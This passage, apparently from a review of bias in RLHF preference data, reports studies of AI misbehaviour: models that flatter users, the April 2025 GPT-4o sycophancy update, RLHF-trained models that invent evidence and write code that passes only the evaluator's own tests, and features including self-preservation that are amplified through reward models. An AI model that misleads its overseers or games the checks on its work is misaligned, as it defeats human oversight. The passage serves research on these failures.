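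The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. The resulting models beat the starting models in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets. Models trained with the ordinary reward models did about as well, at 58%, 58% and 63%. Language models judged the comparisons, and they may favour length themselves. But length can't fully explain these wins, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% and 52% of comparisons, despite being longer than the answers from the length-trained models. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving too far from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding, so the models learned to be more descriptive instead.

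These experiments are more informative about reward models than about annotators, whose labels favoured longer answers only slightly. A reward model trained on the WebGPT labels correctly predicted 61.5% of test labels. When the researchers balanced the training data for length, the resulting model predicted 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The first model had apparently learned little except length, perhaps because the annotators' other reasons for preferring an answer were harder to learn.

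Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that crowd workers' quality ratings rose with length until the answers became repetitive. This could be a bias, but the longer answers may also have been more informative, and the researchers did not keep the content constant. The evidence that annotators overrate length is therefore weaker than the evidence that reward models do.

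Layout is hard to separate from length because longer answers often have headings and bulleted lists. This formatting can also help readers find what they need. Neither Singhal and colleagues nor Hosking and colleagues varied the layout while keeping the words the same, so their results can't show whether annotators reward formatting for its own sake.

### Confidence and factual errors

Hosking and colleagues tested tone more directly. They gave five models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative while writing summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowd workers marked the errors in the answers, and the authors carefully checked a subset themselves. The table leaves out refusals:

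| Hidden instruction | Answers in which crowd workers marked a factual error | Answers in which the authors marked one |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, although the authors counted the most errors there. The workers were asked whether the facts were wrong, so a preference for confident writing can't explain this.

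Each of the authors' percentages comes from about 60 answers or fewer, and the authors knew what they were testing. The instructions also changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong, and refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Still, a difference in content doesn't easily explain why workers marked fewer errors where the authors found more.

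The workers were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. They were paid 60 pence per pair and typically earned more than £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for several kinds of error. They were still paying attention, because when the researchers included an answer written for a different prompt in a first experiment, workers rated it lower more than 97% of the time. But workers also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these answers, although neither kind of error depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers formed an overall impression first and then judged the details to match.

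A separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered these ratings most. Factual errors lowered them much less, even though the analysis counted only errors that other crowd workers had noticed. Confident answers also got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and rated quality. The researchers acknowledge that being good may also make an answer sound more assertive.

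### Agreement with the user

A sycophantic answer seeks the user's approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a false belief or praising a weak poem. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether annotators reward this. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or more concise. They then used the features to predict the annotators' choices:

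P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is that feature's weight. If the weight for friendliness is 0.24 and A is friendlier but otherwise equal to B, the formula gives A a 56% chance of winning.

This formula predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chances of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

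The analysis adjusts for many other qualities, but it doesn't separate flattering users from serving them well. GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". If a user asks for a vegetarian recipe, an answer without meat matches their preferences, and annotators should choose it.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore checked whether the user deserved agreement. A language model classified each user's claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of several other types. It also graded how far each answer challenged or endorsed the claim. In a test on 299 examples, this grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time. The researchers calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one:

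| Users' claims | Anthropic's dataset | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and much of it came from claims that deserved agreement. Chatbot Arena's result for invalid moral or interpersonal claims is a clear exception. Its voters usually judge answers to their own questions, whereas the crowd workers in Anthropic's dataset judged as if they had written the requests. People may be more forgiving of agreement when the opinion is their own, but the datasets also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the answers.

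The effect of high stakes also differed between datasets. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, but in Anthropic's dataset it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. In Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries, it stayed near zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators have no general preference for flattery, and that the signal depends on who judges, what they see and what instructions they are given.

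Their margins don't adjust for length, truthfulness or writing quality, so an agreeable answer may have won for other reasons. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for such qualities but did not establish whether the user was right. Neither analysis does both, so the size of the bias towards unwarranted agreement is still uncertain.

Sharma and colleagues also tested cases where the user was wrong, using 266 misconceptions such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, five crowd workers chose between an answer that explained why it was wrong and an answer that argued for it. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. For the hardest group, a reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

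The false answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had instructed a model to deceive people and then picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The workers couldn't look anything up, and they were judging replies to someone else's belief. The experiment therefore measures how easily a well-written falsehood fools a third party. People who already held the belief might be easier to persuade.

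The paper also found that the reward model scored the false answer above a short truthful reply, such as "I don't think that's right," 95% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a bias towards flattery than it seems, because a reward model that favoured detail but not flattery might do the same.

### Familiar wording

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators also favour typical text. Psychologists have found that people like what they have seen before and that easily processed text seems truer and better. To measure how typical an answer was, the researchers calculated how probable a language model found its wording before any preference training. They then fitted this formula:

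score = true quality + α × log(probability of the text) + noise

If α is positive, annotators score typical text higher than its quality deserves. The researchers tested this on 6,874 pairs from NVIDIA's HelpSteer data in which both answers had the same correctness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using one language model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another. More predictable answers therefore got higher helpfulness ratings even when they were rated equally correct.

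This could make a trained model less varied. If several answers are equally good, training makes each one's final chance proportional to

(chance before training)^(1 + α/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose a model knows three equally funny coffee jokes and tells them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the chances become 78%, 20% and 2%. If α is four times β, the model tells the first joke 97% of the time. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse.

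Answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity or relevance, and clear writing is often predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that generated text is worse when it is very probable or very improbable, and that making word choice more random adds more incoherence than novelty. Part of α may therefore reflect a sensible preference for coherent text.

Preference labels are only one influence on the variety of a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on example answers can leave a model less varied or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and dataset, though it cites evidence that preference training in particular reduces variety. Prompting can recover some of the lost variety. In *Verbalized Sampling*, asking a model for several answers along with their probabilities made its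 creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time.

### When checking isn't enough

More careful checking should reduce these errors, but training on approval can make errors harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this on two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the passage and a model's argument for its choice. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests.

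The researchers compared models before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew which model had answered.

| Task and training reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
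| Reading, with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing the two easiest tests | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

The share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the models were hardly more accurate. In the first reading experiment, people ended up doing worse than chance. The figures on accepted errors cover only questions that both models got wrong, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions the models failed.

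Laziness doesn't explain the results either. Readers used their full three minutes before and after the model was trained. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most evaluators got worse (71% and 76% in the two reading experiments, and 90% in programming).

The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented more convincing evidence, and their arguments contained fewer contradictions. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but often failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's incorrect programs were also more tangled, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of reading the code.

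When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem. But the programming reward was a stand-in for human judgement, and all the models were small by 2026 standards, with about seven billion parameters. The study also doesn't show how well evaluators would do if they had hours instead of minutes, or better tools.

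### What annotators believe about the model

An annotator's trust in AI can also affect their judgement. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels suggested by an AI system. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected, and the half who liked AI least were more accurate overall. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that evaluators may defer too readily to a system they believe knows more than they do.

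Beliefs about what a model can do may change which answer an annotator ought to prefer. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but if an annotator prefers it and the trained car drives imperfectly, the car may go over the edge.

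The same could happen with text. An annotator might prefer an answer that gives an exact drug dose over one that suggests asking a pharmacist, because the dose in this answer is correct. A model trained on such choices might then give exact doses that it doesn't reliably know.

Dandekar and colleagues argue that annotators should judge by what the model will be able to do after training. In a simplified case with one misjudged action, they prove that the average loss is at most δ/(1 − γ), where δ is the size of the misjudgement and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. If δ is 1 point and γ is 0.9, the average loss can't exceed 10 points.

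In a human study, they also found that simple interventions could change people's beliefs about an agent's abilities, which significantly changed their preferences. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose estimating what evaluators believe about a system and using those estimates to interpret their feedback. This would help only if developers could estimate the beliefs well enough, and Lang and Forré analyse when the feedback would still be ambiguous.

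### Correct labels that teach a bias

A reward model can learn a bias even if the annotators have none. A label records which answer won but not why, so the model can learn to reward any feature that usually accompanies good answers, even if that feature doesn't make them better. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* with a model they built so that its better answers tended to contain an irrelevant keyword.

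People who compared the answers mostly chose the better ones. As a result, only the chosen answer contained the keyword in 36% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 1.3%. GPT-4.1 supplied the labels in the main experiment, and they showed a similar pattern. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on its labels gave the answer with the keyword a higher score in 77% of such pairs. After reinforcement learning, almost every answer contained the keyword, compared with 19% before.

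Using a simpler selection method, Hahm and colleagues got similar results with brand promotion, political propaganda and a model's efforts to preserve itself. They call the effect alignment tampering because the model's own answers shape the data that trains it, though the model doesn't need to intend anything. Existing remedies did not fully solve the problem without making the answers worse. The researchers deliberately created the link between quality and the unwanted feature, so the results don't show how often such strong links arise naturally.

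The same mechanism may contribute to the length bias in reward models. If good answers are often long, the labels will favour long answers even when annotators care only about quality. A developer who finds that a reward model scores long answers higher therefore can't conclude that the annotators preferred length itself.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

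The update combined several changes, including the new reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changes to how ChatGPT used memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. The company's early view was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not report, in either statement, a test that removed only the clicks, so how much user ratings contributed is unknown.

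User ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, and most of OpenAI's automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' favourable reaction and later called this the wrong decision. A trial based on approval was poorly suited to catch the problem, because a model that had learned to please users would do well in it.

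Users did like the update, so the objection that people may just want warmer answers applies here too. OpenAI replied that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user can rate a pleasant answer highly and later make a worse decision because of it. Asking users whether a model is flattering them may not help much. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

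OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over concerns about a model's behaviour, even if users in a trial preferred the new version.

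## Who the annotators are and whose judgements they carry

Almost anyone may overrate a long or confident answer, but other biases depend on whom a developer hires. Suppose a user asks how to get an elderly father to stop driving, and all 40 annotators on the project are graduates in their twenties. All 40 prefer the answer that advises taking his keys, while most older users would prefer the one that suggests a driving assessment first. The annotators read carefully, always agree with each other, and would choose the same answer again next week. Attention checks, agreement statistics and repeated items would therefore not reveal this bias.

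This kind of systematic bias comes from how annotators are selected. Hiring more people in the same way doesn't remove it, because the labels converge on the preferences of the people recruiters reach, who may differ from the people who will use the model.

### The early OpenAI and Anthropic pools

Most of what developers have published about their annotators dates from 2020 to 2022. OpenAI's annotators for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* came from a range of countries and age groups but were more likely to be White and American. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues surveyed their roughly 40 contractors, and 19 replied. Of those who gave a nationality, 44% were Filipino or Bangladeshi and 17% were American.

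Anthropic published figures for two groups of US crowd workers in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The researchers picked the workers in the smaller, "select" group for the quality of their conversations.

| | InstructGPT (19 people) | Anthropic, general (115 people) | Anthropic, select (28 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
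| 55 or older | 5% | 16% | 0% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| Black | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| College degree or higher | 89% | 64% | 71% |

These figures are rough, because one person makes up about five percentage points of the InstructGPT survey and the contractors who didn't reply may differ from those who did. The high level of education is consistent, though. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), another Anthropic paper, reports that 66% of its crowd workers had a degree, compared with 33% in US census figures. Google's crowd workers for an early chatbot skewed towards people aged 25 to 34, and *LaMDA* (2022) warns that they might not reflect the chatbot's users.

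Anthropic's two groups also suggest that choosing annotators by a criterion unrelated to age can change the age mix. Nobody in the select group was 55 or older. A random draw of 28 people from a pool with the general group's age mix would produce that result only about 1% of the time.

Even an accurate count of annotators may not reflect whose choices make up the dataset. Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 crowd workers supplied about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. If one of them had unusual tastes, those tastes would have influenced the data far more than the same tastes in someone who labelled only a few pairs.

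OpenAI also selected annotators for their judgement. Ouyang and colleagues asked applicants to flag sensitive text and rank answers, then compared the results with their own, looking for roughly 75% agreement on each test. They also graded answers that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts. For legal reasons they couldn't hire by demographic group, so they asked applicants to name the topics or cultural groups for which they could judge sensitive speech.

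Casper and colleagues see a clear selection effect in this procedure. A test of agreement removes careless applicants, but it also removes careful ones whose judgements differ from the researchers'. In a hypothetical group of 100 careful applicants, sixty share the researchers' taste and agree with them on 80% of comparisons, while forty have a different taste and agree on 65%. If the pass mark is 15 out of 20, about 48 of the sixty pass but only about 10 of the forty. The minority taste falls from 40% of applicants to 17% of those hired, and agreement among those hired is higher than among the applicants.

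### What developers disclose now

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the public documents for six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen), including those for GPT-5 and Claude 4. One of his ten questions was how developers hire, select and prepare annotators. For the recent models, he found only a few general statements about this.

OpenAI's documents from GPT-4 onwards add nothing about its annotators. Anthropic said for Claude 3, and similarly for Claude 4, that outside platforms engage and manage its data workers, whose tasks include choosing preferred outputs. Google wrote that it considered diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives" on Gemini, but did not say whether these included preference labels. Meta described reading and writing tests for the people who wrote example answers for Llama 2, but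 did not say how many annotators it had or who they were.

The early surveys are a poor guide to current annotator pools, because OpenAI's projects have grown much larger since then. The 2026 reporting on OpenAI's Project Lily concentrates on the contractors' tasks and pay. Chalkidis, who last updated his survey in September 2025, notes that most training data is now model-generated in some of the model families he studied.

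### How background affects labels

Much of the research on annotators' backgrounds concerns offensive language. *Bridging the Gap* cites Sap and colleagues (2022), among others, for the point that political groups may disagree about toxicity. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites the same study as evidence that annotators' attitudes can influence subjective judgements. It also cites a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which tweets in African American Language were more likely to be labelled "offensive". African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by Black people in the US and Canada.

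Aroyo and colleagues created the DICES dataset in 2023 to study how people's safety judgements of chatbot conversations differ, and they treat disagreement as information about safety instead of error. PRISM, the dataset in which some people gave the same answer different scores, has about 1,500 participants from 75 countries. That is an average of only 20 people per country, too few to establish what a typical person in each country prefers. But PRISM does show that preferences are subjective and depend on context, according to *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

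Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, compared groups directly. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, and each rated five answers on five qualities, using a five-point scale. All the prompts concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety training. The researchers adjusted for country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity together, and found these differences:

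| Group and comparison | Quality | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 18% lower |
| Men and women | Stereotypical bias | 20.9% lower |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitivity | 27.9% higher |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher |
| Black and White participants | Sensitivity | 58% higher |
| Black and White participants | Emotional awareness | 44% higher |
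| People aged 51–60 and younger people | Helpfulness | 40.6% lower |

The differences between groups are smaller than the percentages suggest. The statistical method works with odds, so "18% lower" probably means 18% lower odds of a high rating. If half of women rate an answer as toxic, about 45% of men would. Similarly, if half of White participants call an answer emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would.

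Many comparisons showed no significant difference. Annotators' politics had no significant effect on toxicity ratings, which doesn't fit easily with Sap and colleagues' findings. The prompts may explain this, since people who disagree about racist language may not disagree in the same way about answers on gender.

### Group averages and individual annotators

Groups of annotators can differ on average even when group membership is a poor predictor of one person's label. Suppose 50% of women and 45% of men call an answer toxic, in a pool with equal numbers of each. The best guess for an unknown annotator's label is "not toxic", which is right 52.5% of the time. Knowing the annotator's gender doesn't improve this accuracy, because "not toxic" is still the best guess for men and is as good as "toxic" for women.

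The average difference can still affect training, because a reward model learns from all the annotators' judgements combined. If the same difference appeared in choices between two answers, replacing an all-female pool with an all-male one would change one answer's share of the choices from 50% to 45%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this would change the gap between the two answers' scores by 0.2 for every such pair.

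Ali and colleagues' agreement figures support the same distinction. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants and 0.44 among Black participants. With agreement this low, one conservative's rating is a poor guide to another's, so a developer can't represent conservatives by hiring one or two of them.

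Group membership is a better guide on some political questions. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians on whether to keep special privileges for Malays and other indigenous groups. Nationally, 49% supported the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. Assuming that every Malay respondent supported the privileges would still be wrong for more than one in four. Chua and colleagues warn against treating ethnicity or region as if it determined a person's preference.

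Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* that balanced output doesn't require balanced individuals, because people with distinct and even one-sided views can expose each other's blind spots. This is a reason for developers to recruit annotators for the range of their views, for which gender or ethnicity may be a weak substitute.

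### From labels to models

Santurkar and colleagues (2023) measured how closely models' opinions match those of different groups in the US. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises their results, reporting that models trained with RLHF moved towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people, and reflected older and religious adults less well. Chalkidis adds that models without this training were closer to people with low incomes and moderate views. The comparison suggests that something in the later training moved the models' opinions, but this training includes much more than annotators' choices.

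An experiment can isolate the annotators' effect by changing only whose labels a model learns from. Ali and colleagues did this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used DPO to train separate versions on different groups' ratings, with an equal number of ratings from each group. GPT-4o mini then scored these versions' answers.

Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White participants' ratings outscored those trained on Black participants' ratings by a similar amount. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores about 3.5 points lower than training on men's. The choice of annotators can therefore change a model, but how the researchers combined ratings mattered more. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 8 points more than majority voting did.

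Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware, yet the models trained on those ratings scored lower. Generous ratings may have led the training to reward mediocre answers. Alternatively, GPT-4o mini's scores may reflect a standard closer to that of the liberal and White participants. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the experts' standard could lean the same way. The experiment shows that the groups' labels lead to different models, but it can't establish which group judged emotional awareness better.

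Mire and colleagues tested for bias in 17 reward models that other teams had already trained. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a test set that pairs a better answer with a worse one, and used rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American Language. After translation, all 17 models ranked the better answer first less often, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. One prompt was a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. In mainstream English, a reward model scored a refusal above an answer that gave the PIN, but in the translated version it scored the answer with the PIN higher.

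The researchers also had the models score the same text in both varieties. On the RewardBench texts, every model scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But on 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American Language significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference.

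Awkward translation may account for part of the penalty on the RewardBench texts. When speakers of African American Language checked some of the translation rules in an earlier study, they rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. In the test on human-written texts, the researchers had to score the texts without a prompt, and nobody knows how that affects the scores. The evidence that reward models are less accurate on the translated texts is therefore stronger than the evidence that they penalise the dialect itself.

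Neither test shows that the bias came from annotators. Annotators who find the dialect offensive could have passed that attitude on through their labels, but a reward model could also do badly because its underlying language model was pretrained on little African American Language.

### Why annotators can't take all the blame

The same difficulty applies to political opinions. Casper and colleagues point to OpenAI's selection of annotators but write that the exact cause of the political shift after RLHF remains unclear. The published surveys of the InstructGPT and Anthropic annotators don't report political views, so they can't show whether the annotators' politics caused the shift. A large share of InstructGPT's contractors were Filipino or Bangladeshi, which also makes it hard to assume that the labels simply recorded the politics of liberal Americans.

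The text used in pretraining, a model's initial training, is another influence. Chua and colleagues cite evidence that multilingual models tend to answer from the viewpoint of English-speaking cultures even in other languages. They attribute this only partly to the pretraining text, because the tendency can grow after RLHF-style training.

The developer's instructions also affect which answers annotators choose. Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's annotators to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could follow both instructions and choose different answers. The researchers also used a shared chat room to answer annotators' questions about difficult cases, and acknowledged that they were fitting the model to their own preferences as well as the annotators'.

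Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. For much of the project, OpenAI drew these customers from a waiting list that had begun with its employees, which skewed the group towards the company's networks. About 96% of the data was in English. An annotator in Manila might thus judge an answer to an American customer's question by rules written in San Francisco, and the label would partly reflect the annotator, the customer and the people who wrote the rules.

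Annotators can also only choose from the answers they are shown. Ali and colleagues cite a study in which the preferences of 21 leading models varied much less than those of 15,000 people in five countries. If both answers in a pair come from models with the same outlook, even a perfectly representative pool of annotators can only choose the one that expresses that outlook better.

To measure how much of a model's political lean comes from its annotators, researchers would need to keep the starting model, prompts, candidate answers and guidelines the same and change only the annotators. Ali and colleagues' experiment comes close to this design, but it measured toxicity and emotional awareness, not political opinions.

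## Why careful annotators disagree and what a single score does with it

Two careful annotators with the same background can choose different answers from the same pair, because one may want a quick reply and the other a full explanation. Standard training still gives each answer one score, and how a developer combines the labels can determine which answer scores highest.

### Ten causes of disagreement

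In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has labels from 189 people recruited through Prolific, and HelpSteer2 has labels from about 1,000 recruited through Scale AI. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so the researchers obtained the individual labels for all of the roughly 12,000 pairs.

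A pair of answers counts as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. In HelpSteer2, a difference of two points on the five-point scale counted as significant. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had significant preferences for opposite answers.

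The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed a list of ten causes:

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other acts like a command line | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 53 or 356 words on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings in a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
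| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | More or less technical accounts of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether any physical discipline of a pet is acceptable | 16% | 0% |
| The model's abilities | One answer says a garbled sum is impossible to work out and the other guesses its meaning | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | A request for ideas for a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
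| Two ways of refusing | Different replies to a question with a prejudiced premise | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | A false claim about an algorithm | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. For example, annotators may disagree about both the length and the format of a long answer full of headings. According to Zhang and colleagues, more than 75% of the disagreements involve factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt.

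These percentages come from small samples that the researchers coded by hand. Even with 100 pairs, a measured 14% is compatible with a true share of 8% to 22%. To check the categories, three of the researchers coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6, so they often assigned different causes themselves.

The 14% and 24% for errors cover pairs where an answer contained an error, which some annotators may have missed or considered minor. They don't measure annotators' own mistakes. A careless click can't be detected from the answers, so if one answer was long and the other short, a researcher might attribute the resulting disagreement to length.

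The 39% also doesn't prove that tastes differ. Suppose every pair has a better answer and each of four annotators independently misses it 12% of the time. The four will then not be unanimous on 40% of pairs. Pairs with significant preferences on both sides are harder to explain this way, because people make fewer mistakes when the difference is large.

### Experts with different standards

Experts don't necessarily agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists each rated the same 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute practice session, they scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

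The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. It ranged from 0.09 for how clearly an answer stated the limits of AI to 0.30 for active listening. By convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. The raters disagreed most on answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least on answers about ADHD.

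Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different ideas of good care. The first cared most about whether an answer could hurt someone. The second wanted answers that would lead people to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. The third emphasised cultural context, and gave high marks for stating limits only if the answer reminded users that it came from an AI and not a professional. On the same criterion, the first was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

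The third psychiatrist scored 92% of the answers as 2 on this quality. Of the 170 answers that the first psychiatrist scored as 4, the third scored 163 as 2. The average of 4 and 2 is 3, which, as Jafari and colleagues point out, reflects neither psychiatrist's judgement.

Raters with different standards don't always make different choices, however. A psychiatrist who gives almost every answer a 2 may have no strong preference between any two of them. A strict rater and a lenient one can also choose the same answers, but this version of the intraclass correlation counts their difference in strictness as disagreement. The interviews are therefore better evidence than the agreement figures that the raters' principles conflict. The study also had only three raters and did not test whether each would give the same answer the same score twice.

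Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible view of good care. Discussion can help annotators notice a detail they missed, as it seemed to in OpenAI's summary project, but it can't show which approach to psychiatry is correct.

### More than one acceptable answer

A forced choice can also hide that people find both answers acceptable. Chua and colleagues asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge each answer on its own as acceptable or unacceptable. Each of 107 prompts had three answers and three judges. For 85 prompts (79%), a majority of the judges accepted at least two answers.

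The paper's example is the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Training towards a single winner would favour one date, although both are reasonable.

The 79% figure mostly reflects how generous the judges were. They accepted 65% of the answers, and if they had done so at random, about 81% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. When people judged a set of three answers, they accepted more than one 70% of the time, which is a more informative result. But they might still have had a clear favourite, since two acceptable answers need not be equally good.

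### How a 60/40 split becomes one answer

Suppose 60% of careful annotators prefer the longer of two answers and 40% prefer the shorter. The developer can train the reward model on every label, or take a majority vote on each pair and train on the winner. Over many similar pairs, the Bradley-Terry formula gives these results:

| Labels used in training | Labels for the longer answer | Score gap |
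|---|---|---|
| Every label | 60% | 0.41 |
| Majority of 5 annotators | 68% | 0.77 |
| Majority of 101 annotators | 98% | 3.9 |

Majority voting works well if one answer really is better and the other votes are mistakes. If annotators disagree because their tastes differ, majority voting makes a modest majority look almost unanimous, and adding annotators makes the distortion worse.

Training on every label preserves the split in the reward model, but the policy may still ignore the minority. If training fully achieves the usual objective, then:

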